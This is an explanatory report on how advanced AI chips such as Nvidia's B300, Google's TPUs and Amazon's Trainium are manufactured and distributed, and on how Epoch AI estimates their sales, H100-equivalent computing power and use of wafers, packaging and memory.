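# Measuring the supply of advanced AI chips and who can obtain them

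## How an AI accelerator is made and how it reaches a developer

An AI accelerator is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend line. The vendor, the company that designs an accelerator and sells or deploys it, usually owns no chip factory. It hires a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other suppliers provide the memory, contractors build the servers, and the organisation that trains a model often rents the chips from a cloud company. Nobody publishes a full count of accelerators at any stage of production or sale. Researchers infer the numbers from company revenue, prices,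 factory capacity and occasional disclosures, each of which relates to a particular stage.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why people who study AI governance care about these numbers. Chips are detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a lot of power. They are excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object far more easily than anyone can withhold an algorithm. They are quantifiable, because anyone with access can count them and look up their specifications. And few firms make them. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines (which print the finest patterns on silicon) that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues rate data, algorithms and talent below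 computing power on all four properties. Chips are harder for outsiders to count than for an owner or an inspector. Most of the 90% confidence intervals that Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts on its public estimates of chip sales span a factor of about two. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that counting chips would also miss a narrow but dangerous model that needs little computing power.

### From a design to a finished chip

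The Nvidia B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is a useful example of an AI accelerator because it accounted for 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's published methodology for its dataset on chip components. Each B300 "chip" is a package that holds two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a base layer that wires them together.

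Nvidia designs the chip. When a design is complete, the vendor "tapes it out", meaning that it sends the final layout to the foundry. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Clarke's *Nvidia tapes-out B300 Blackwell, says report*, the B300 was intended for TSMC's 4NP process, which Nvidia had also used for the earlier B200. The newspaper *Commercial Times* reported that Nvidia was moving B300 production up to May 2025 on TSMC's 5 nm process, according to a summary in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Kicks off B300 Production Preparation in May* (2025).

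The two reports describe the same technology. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. Sastry and colleagues note that it no longer does, though a lower number still goes with more advanced manufacturing. TSMC's "4 nm" processes belong to its 5 nm family, and Epoch AI prices their wafers accordingly. Anything in that family or denser counts as leading-edge. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's N3P process, which fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

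TSMC makes the logic dies on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, and then cuts them apart. A die can measure at most about 850 mm², so Nvidia puts two dies of nearly that size side by side in the B300 and links them so that software treats them as one processor. Together they have 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as a chip from the previous Hopper generation, such as the H100.

Large dies fail more often than small ones. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none drops exponentially with its area. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of dies that work) is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. If D were 0.05, for illustration, 82% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 67% of 800 mm² dies. Because the larger die also takes up twice the area, one wafer would give about 145 working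 small dies or 59 working large ones, ignoring waste at the edge. Real yields on advanced nodes typically run from 50% to 85%, according to Epoch AI. The yield penalty for large dies is greater on a less mature process, which probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for its latest Ascend chip.

Meanwhile the memory makers build the HBM. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its suppliers. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, with twelve dies per stack in the B300. The B300 has eight stacks of 36 GB each, for a total of 288 GB, compared with 80 GB on an H100. Speed matters as well as capacity, because a logic die does no useful work while it waits for data. HBM can deliver data to the B300 at 8 terabytes a second.

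That speed depends on thousands of very short wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board could carry, so the memory has to sit right beside the logic. TSMC's packaging technology, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), provides the wiring through a shared base layer called an interposer. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 taken from a working server, in which the CoWoS-L variant joins two GPU dies close to the maximum size and eight SK Hynix memory stacks.

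Packaging connects HBM to the logic die, so it cannot start until the memory is on hand. This gives vendors a reason to buy HBM early, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the GPU-related raw materials on Nvidia's books is HBM bought ahead of use. Packaging failures are expensive because the dies and the memory already attached must be scrapped. Epoch estimates yields of 95–99% for the older CoWoS-S variant. CoWoS-L yields started lower, and Epoch still models them as lower, although a design change had fixed the worst of the problem by late 2024. The input that limits production (logic, memory or packaging) has varied from year to year.

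The delays in the table are the ones that Epoch assumes between the use of each input and the sale of the finished accelerator.

| Input | Starting point | Typical delay before sale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Foundry completes the wafer | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks |
| HBM | Memory enters packaging | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| CoWoS | Chip enters the packaging line | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |

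The delays overlap, so adding them up would greatly overstate the total. A completed wafer goes through one to four weeks of testing and cutting. Packaging, final assembly and final testing then take about eight more weeks. These times exclude TSMC's fabrication of the wafer. They are industry averages, and actual times vary by chip and quarter, but they are enough to establish that most of the silicon in chips sold in one quarter left the foundry in the previous quarter.

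### From a finished chip to a developer

Developers train large models on B300s that have been built into servers or racks. Nvidia hires contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, to assemble and test its final products. The largest standard product is the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 B300s and 36 of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Smaller HGX systems hold eight B300s. Server companies such as Dell and Supermicro also buy GPUs and build or sell machines around them. This part of the trade is large. Epoch AI's methodology for its sales estimates cites a 2023 article that put servers packaged by Nvidia itself at only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

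The first buyer of an Nvidia chip may be a server maker or a distributor, and the chip may then be resold once or twice before it reaches its operator. The operator is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest data-centre companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), or a smaller cloud provider. It needs a building with enough power and cooling to run the rack. A B300 can draw up to 1,400 watts, so the GPUs in one NVL72 rack can draw about 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that data centres typically draw around twice the rated power of their AI chips once servers, networking and the building are included, so a single rack may need about 200 kilowatts. Epoch also allows for a further delay between delivery and operation but does not give a typical length.

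The developer, the organisation that trains or runs the models, comes last. Some developers own their machines, but many rent. Nvidia says that AI model makers build and run their products on its hardware at cloud providers. A developer that rents may use a very large number of B300s without appearing in Nvidia's sales.

### Chips for many buyers and chips for one

Nvidia sells the B300 and AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to anyone who can pay, as long as export rules allow the sale. Google and Amazon design their accelerators mainly for their own data centres and serve outside customers largely by renting out the computing power.

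Companies that design custom chips of this kind usually work with a partner. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, a large American chip designer, turns that architecture into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce would cost Google $2,500. Amazon does more of the work on its Trainium chips itself, through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Marvell and Alchip assist with Trainium, reportedly on much less lucrative terms than Broadcom's.

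A company that designs its own AI chip doesn't have to pay Nvidia's prices or rely on Nvidia choosing to supply it. It still faces much the same manufacturing limits, because TPUs and Trainium chips also need HBM and TSMC's wafers and CoWoS packaging. According to Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership, Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, which would make the TPU partly an open-market chip.

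### The H100-equivalent

Adding a million Trainium2 chips to a million B300s gives two million chips and very little information, since one B300 does several times the work of one Trainium2. Researchers therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

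H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ H100's peak 8-bit rate)

The rates are "dense" ones, without the higher figures that vendors advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's rated speed, so about 1.5 of them equal one H100e. Amazon said in February 2026 that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", or about 930,000 H100e. Nvidia rates the B300 at 5 petaFLOPS (5 thousand trillion operations a second) at 8 bits and the Hopper generation at 2, so one B300 is worth 2.5 H100e. By rated speed, about 370,000 B300s would match those 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

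The choice of number format can change how chips compare. Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the ratio between two chips is usually about the same in any format. The B300, however, runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI bases H100e on total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by their bit length. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, according to Nvidia's figures. The B300 has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, so it counts as either 2.5 or 3.75 H100e. One estimate can therefore be 50% higher than another for the same number of B300s.

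Even when everyone uses the same number format, H100e leaves out memory, networking, software and actual use. The B200 and the B300 count equally because they have the same 8-bit rating, but the B300 has 50% more memory and can hold a larger model. Similarly, 72 GPUs in one rack have nearly the same H100e as nine separate eight-GPU servers, but the rack's GPUs all exchange data at full speed and can handle jobs that the separate servers would manage less efficiently. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated performance than Nvidia's do because Huawei's programming tools are less mature. H100e also counts chips in full when they are still in their shipping crates, and in clusters of tens of thousands of chips, part of the hardware sits idle waiting for data.

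Epoch AI argues that operations per second is the single most useful measure because the chips are built to perform operations. That seems right for comparing national or company totals, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular cluster suits a particular job, especially when memory speed limits performance.

### Four meanings of "supply"

"Supply" can refer to chips made, chips sold, chips installed or chips available to a given developer. These quantities sometimes differ by a lot.

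Production can run well ahead of sales. Reuters reported that at the end of 2025 Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Epoch AI has to add those chips to its production figures separately, because they had used wafers, HBM and packaging but had not yet brought in revenue.

The evidence often leaves unclear whether chips that have been sold are also installed. Amazon's word "landed", for example, could mean delivered or operational, and Epoch AI allows for both readings. Epoch's sales estimates aim to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but its evidence for TPUs concerns what Broadcom has manufactured, so the stage at which chips are counted varies somewhat by vendor. Epoch also does not subtract retired chips from cumulative sales, though it expects the effect to be small while the stock is growing this fast.

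Availability to a developer is the hardest of the four to observe because it depends on rental contracts as well as hardware. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites serving Anthropic had about a million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025. Amazon owns those chips, and Anthropic is probably their main user. Epoch's ownership dataset assigns Trainium chips to Amazon. Its separate dataset on users, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), covers the computing power that developers use for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns it. Adding Amazon's total from the first dataset to Anthropic's from the second would count many of the same chips twice.

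## Estimating how many chips each vendor sells

Sales are easier to estimate than the number of chips installed or in use, because listed companies have to publish their revenue every quarter. They rarely publish how many chips brought that revenue in. Researchers fill the gap by dividing money by price:

units of a chip = accelerator revenue × that chip's share of the revenue ÷ its average price

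For Nvidia, the revenue figure comes almost directly from the company's accounts. Researchers estimate the share and the price from earnings calls, analysts' notes and press reports, and these estimates introduce most of the error. AMD doesn't usually publish its accelerator revenue, and researchers need a different approach for Google and Amazon, which have mostly not sold their chips.

Epoch AI uses this method for much of its AI Chip Sales dataset. It publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and Google models, so outsiders can follow the steps and rerun them with different assumptions.

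### From revenue to a range

Nvidia splits its reported data-centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware, since software and cloud services brought in only about $2 billion in 2024. It then divides that hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls.

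In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell generation. Most Blackwell chips then were GB200s, meaning B200s in systems that also contain Nvidia's general-purpose processors. Epoch puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. Nvidia would have sold about 333,000 chips at the low price and 262,000 at the high one.

Price is one of several uncertain inputs, which Epoch combines in a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation randomly draws a value for every input from a range set by the researchers, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch uses the median result as its estimate and the central 90% of results as its interval. It models prices with a log-normal distribution, which treats the true price as equally likely to be above 1.2 times the central value or below the central value divided by 1.2.

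Independent errors partly cancel in such a simulation. Suppose the 90% intervals for a chip's revenue share and its price each extend a factor of 1.2 either side of the centre. If the share were at the top of its range and the price at the bottom, the count would be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the central estimate, but that combination is unlikely. If the inputs are log-normal, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the 90% interval for the count extends a factor of only 1.2^√2, or about 1.29, either side of the centre.

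Errors tend to cancel out across quarters only if they are independent. A price estimate that is too high for one quarter is probably too high for the next, and then adding up quarters does not help. The interval also does not allow for a true value far outside the range the researchers chose.

In its January 2026 run, Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 215,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, in the third quarter of 2022, with an interval of 166,000 to 279,000. The evidence for Google's chips is thinner. Epoch estimates about 20,700 TPU v4i chips for the last two months of 2022, and the upper limit of 31,200 is 2.5 times the lower limit.

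### Nvidia's own figures as a check

Reported prices for the H100 vary a lot. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Some reports give the price of the chip alone, while others give a share of the whole server's price. In one cost breakdown that Epoch cites, an eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than its eight GPUs.

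The H200 also makes the average price harder to estimate. It has 61 GB more memory than the H100. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75%. One analyst predicted that H200s would make up most Hopper sales from mid-2024, but Epoch estimates their share at about 25% in the third quarter of that year.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that provide a rare check on these estimates. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding China, which is $25,000 each. But Epoch's quarterly estimates of Hopper's share of compute revenue add up to about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would buy about 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would buy 4.2 million, which fits his count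 much better but not his average price. Epoch's full model gives 4.3 million.

Both of Huang's numbers look rounded, which could account for part of the missing $26 billion. He may also have left out revenue from the non-GPU parts of the complete servers Nvidia sells. Epoch's Hopper total includes sales of the L40, a lower-end data-centre chip, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. The A100 and Blackwell may also have brought in more revenue than the model estimates.

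The close match on Hopper units is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Huang's figure helped to set the estimate and so isn't an independent test of it. According to Epoch's changelog for January 2026, a bug had made the Nvidia code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than the researchers intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of Hopper sales above the number that Nvidia had apparently disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started.

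Blackwell is a better test of Epoch's model because Epoch left the mismatch with Huang's figure uncorrected. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, again excluding China. He counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so his figure equals 3 million chips in the usual sense. The model's estimate is about 15% lower, at 2.54 million chips (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s). Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since 2.54 million packages hold about 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up.

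One possible cause is that the model attributes some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Suppose it overestimates Hopper sales by 300,000 chips, at roughly $29,000 each. Moving that $9 billion to Blackwell would add about 225,000 chips at $39,000 each, which is about the average price that Epoch's ranges imply for this mix of B200s and B300s. That would close half the gap.

Prices could explain the rest. Epoch assumes that Nvidia sold every Blackwell chip in a GB200 or GB300 system, but standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less, and B100s cost even less. An average price of about $33,000 per chip would close the whole gap without moving any revenue. If many of the missing chips are B100s, Epoch's estimate of computing power is more accurate than its chip count, because B100s are also slower.

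### Google's chips through Broadcom's accounts

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys from Broadcom. Epoch works out what Google pays for them using Broadcom's reported AI semiconductor revenue, which was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65–70% of this revenue and networking products make up the rest. At 65%, revenue from custom accelerators was about $13 billion.

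The next step is to estimate Google's part of the $13 billion. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting that from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue of $8–8.5 billion that year leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch then assumes that Google's chip spending grew about as fast as its total capital spending, roughly 75%, and arrives at $12–13 billion for 2025. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

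This subtraction may leave too much for Google because Epoch makes no deduction for ByteDance in 2024. Counterpoint Research believes Broadcom's three established custom-chip customers in 2025 were Google, Meta and ByteDance.

TPUs had no market price in this period. Epoch adds up the cost of the logic die, the HBM, the packaging and smaller parts such as the circuit board, and gets $4,600 to $5,500 for a TPU v7. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

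price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, the two ends of Epoch's range, so the same budget buys 43% more chips at the lower margin. The bank UBS has estimated 55%, and Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50% on an earnings call in early 2026. Epoch's resulting median price for a v7 is $12,000, the same as *The Information* reported. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

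Researchers also have to guess which TPU models Google was buying. At Epoch's median prices, $12 billion would pay for 1 million v7 chips or about 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e. Epoch revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, after experts advised that Google switches production to new models faster than Epoch had assumed. These revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total computing power by 36%. Correcting the mix can therefore change the estimated computing power substantially even when the estimated number of chips barely changes.

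The newest figures are for the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Their total computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster.

Broadcom's accounts are becoming a less reliable guide to Google's purchases because some of Broadcom's AI chip revenue now comes from other customers. AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had started shipping OpenAI's first chip. Two more customers expected shipments from late 2026, and Meta's next large order was due to start arriving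 in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Assigning about 90% of custom-chip revenue to Google was fairly safe for 2025, but HSBC forecast a share of only 78% for 2026.

### AMD's undivided revenue

AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that covers both its Instinct accelerators and its EPYC server processors (CPUs), and it doesn't regularly break that figure down. It did say that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch uses these two figures to estimate revenue for the other quarters.

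The evidence for 2025 is poorer. AMD lost sales in China to new American export controls, and demand for its MI325X was weak. Epoch thinks that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue fell from nearly half at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered when the MI350 series arrived. For the third quarter, it estimates Instinct revenue at about $1.5–2.3 billion. If AMD had sold only MI350-series chips, at $22,000 to $30,000 each, it would have shipped between 50,000 and 105,000 of them. The count would be higher if it also sold older chips, because large buyers such as Microsoft reportedly paid only about $10,000 for an MI300X.

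### The Trainium2 correction

Amazon does not publish quarterly revenue figures for its Trainium chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch AI's original account of its methods, therefore bases its estimate on data centres. It estimates that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

To estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, You and colleagues started with the two Amazon Project Rainier sites that serve Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and in Mississippi. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, they estimated that New Carlisle had about 1 million chips and the Mississippi site had 300,000 by early January 2026. They judged that these 1.3 million chips were about half of all Trainium2 chips.

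The evidence for that fraction was indirect. Amazon had said that Trainium2 rental revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, soon after the sites came online, which suggested that the sites held most of the rented chips. SemiAnalysis thought that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before the two sites came online, was about 15% of its year-end level. Omdia, a market research firm, had counted 1.3 million Amazon AI chips of all kinds in 2024 alone. Morgan Stanley's evidence pointed to a lower total. It had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, but You and colleagues judged that this now looked like an underestimate.

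On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced a figure of just over 1.4 million, which Epoch adopted on 23 March. The original estimate had been about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which was well below the bottom of the estimate's range. The ambiguity of "landed" adds perhaps 10% uncertainty either way, far too little to explain the error.

The original estimate of total Trainium2 chips was too high by a factor of 1.79 because of two errors. It overcounted the chips at the two sites, which inflated the total by a factor of 1.26, and it underestimated the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips, which inflated the total by a further factor of 1.42. Epoch now thinks that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle in late December, which makes about 1.03 million at the two sites together. Based on Amazon's total, the sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, compared with 52% in the original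 estimate.

Chips at known sites set a minimum. To estimate the total, a researcher also has to know how many chips are elsewhere, which better images of the known sites can't show. Epoch has since rerun the calculation with explicit ranges, assuming that the two sites have 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. The result is 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The interval includes Amazon's number, near its lower end, but the central estimate is still 36% too high.

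Morgan Stanley's forecast came closer, even though it was about a year old. Adding its 1.1 million chips for 2025 to the roughly 300,000 that Epoch now assigns to 2024 gives about 1.4 million. The forecast was more useful than another clue about Anthropic's share would have been, because it drew on a different stage of production from the data-centre evidence. You et al. had this forecast but gave it too little weight.

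The numbers of Amazon's other chips are still uncertain. A SemiAnalysis chart implies about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while Omdia's total implies roughly 1 million. The disagreement matters less for computing power than for chip counts, because each of these older chips has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. Even at the higher count, they would provide about a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon's custom chips. As of February 2026, Epoch left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

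### Totals, vendor shares and growth

The first release of the dataset put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, before any overhead for servers and buildings. The later methodology gives about 20 million H100e through the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them sold that year.

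Revisions account for some of the difference between 15 million and 20 million. Between the two estimates, Epoch raised its figure for Google's computing power, cut its figure for Amazon's, and added the Chinese designer Cambricon. The Trainium2 correction nearly halved the count for that chip but removed only about 730,000 H100e, or 5% of the original total. Nvidia is so large that a 15% error in its sales would change the total more than the Trainium2 correction did.

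Epoch's spending data show how the market was divided in the last quarter of 2025, when buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips Epoch tracks. The shares in the table are calculated from its figures for spending and performance per dollar.

| Chip | Spending, Q4 2025 ($ billion) | Share of spending | Share of rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.0 | 53% | 53% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.5 | 26% | 20% |
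| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.6 | 1% | under 1% |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.6 | 3% | 7% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 | 2% | 4% |
| Others, including other TPUs, AMD and Huawei | 9.0 | 15% | 16% |

Nvidia received 80% of the revenue and supplied 73% of the performance. The performance column uses total processing performance, which favours the GB300 because of its fast 4-bit mode. Nvidia's share drops to about 68% if the GB300 is rated at 8 bits. Its cumulative share over the years is lower still, somewhat above 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest.

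Google's and Amazon's shares of spending are small partly because Epoch counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whose profit margins are much smaller than Nvidia's. On that basis, a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e bought almost six times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on an H100. This overstates the TPU's advantage for outside customers, who would pay Google more than Google pays its partners.

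Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

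An earlier, often repeated estimate is that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. That estimate covers the accumulated stock rather than each quarter's sales, and it includes the surge of 2023, so the slower rate is the better guide to 2026. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, vendors will have sold very roughly 45 million H100e by the end of the year.

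Better chips have contributed more than higher spending to the recent growth in computing power. Spending on tracked chips rose 63%, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's quarterly figures in constant dollars. Average performance per dollar rose 91%, largely because of the switch to Blackwell. Together, these increases meant that spending in 2025 bought about three times as much computing power as in 2024. Performance per dollar has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%, but the gains come in bursts as new chip generations take over.

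Measures that include more than arithmetic speed can give quite different growth rates. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of how well the world's chips can run AI models, based on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. On this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

The totals leave out several vendors. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about as fast as an H100 on paper, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year. The totals also omit Microsoft's Maia, Tesla's Dojo, and chips from the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova.

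Epoch thinks all of these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock. It admits its research on most of them is shallow, and it relies partly on the argument that the industry would be talking about any newcomer as large as AMD. That is reasonable for 2025 but will get harder to defend. According to MarketBeat's transcript, Broadcom expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA capacity for Meta through 2028 and has a contract for 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027 alone.

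### Other trackers

Several research firms track the same market, and the little they publish provides a rough check on Epoch's estimates. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) put the market at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and forecast $220 billion for the year. Epoch's spending data come to $51 billion and $196 billion. TechInsights' totals are 12–14% higher, but they also include AI CPUs, so the gap for the same products may be smaller. Similar spending totals can still correspond to different chip counts if the firms assume different prices.

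Other published figures are hard to compare. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* forecasts that Google's TPU shipments will grow by more than 40% in 2026 but gives no starting number. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that shipments of servers with custom AI chips will triple between 2024 and 2027, or grow about 44% a year, but the number of chips per server varies by design. Omdia's figure of 1.3 million Amazon chips in 2024 does count chips, but without a breakdown by model, nobody outside the firm can tell whether it conflicts with Amazon's later disclosure.

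The closed trackers may well have better information than the open one. SemiAnalysis says it told paying clients in August 2025 about "massive upward revisions" to TPU orders for 2026, and in September that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. But this is the firm's own account of a success, and non-subscribers have no list of its wrong calls to compare it with. They also can't check whether a number refers to dies, packages or delivered servers, the kind of ambiguity that made 3 million Blackwell chips look like 6 million.

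Epoch's dataset also has this problem because it uses closed sources as inputs. To divide Trainium2 deliveries between 2024 and 2025, Epoch's researchers measured the bars on a SemiAnalysis chart that showed relative growth without absolute numbers. Their price ranges for Nvidia also rely on SemiAnalysis. An open estimate may therefore agree with a closed one because they share a source, and only the closed tracker's staff can find out how much of the agreement is independent.

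## Converting chip counts into wafers, packaging and memory

Accelerators differ so much in die size and memory that a chip count alone doesn't show which input limited production. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components model starts with the estimated number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold, calculates the logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM used to make them, and divides each total by an estimate of world supply. If the four companies used nearly all of an input, that input may have limited production. If they appear to have used more than the total supply, either the sales estimate or the supply estimate is wrong. As of November 2026, the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* run from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

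### What a million B300s need

The model has one demand formula for each input:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

"Chips" means finished accelerators. Dies per wafer depends on the size of the die and on how many dies each accelerator needs, so for a two-die chip such as the B300 it is the number of pairs. The yields are the shares of dies and packages that work. Packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on a 300 mm packaging wafer, which Epoch estimates from the area of the logic dies plus an 11 × 11 mm square for each HBM stack. The memory capacity of each chip is public, while the price per GB comes from analysts and press reports. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package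 wastes its logic dies, packaging and memory.

A million B300s would require 50,000 logic wafers, using round numbers for the yields. About 60 dies of nearly the maximum size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 chips with two dies each. If 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work, each wafer gives 30 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 20 finished chips. The million chips also need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers if 15 packages fit on each. Their memory comes to 288 million GB, which costs $4.3 billion at an assumed $15 per GB, or $4.5 billion including packaging losses.

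### What the factories supplied

TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process node. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm brought in 28% and 5 nm brought in 35%. Epoch turns that revenue into a worldwide number of wafers:

wafers worldwide = TSMC's revenue from the node ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity

TSMC's 3 nm revenue that quarter was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, so the worldwide figure is about 445,000. Neither the price nor the share is public. Epoch allows $17,000 to $22,000 for the price and 85% to 95% for the share, which puts the worldwide figure between 383,000 (both at the high end) and 554,000 (both at the low end). The same method gives about 640,000 wafers for the 5 nm family, which includes the B300's process.

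Epoch's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer shipments are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025. This consistent gap suggests that the true average wafer price is somewhat above $20,000.

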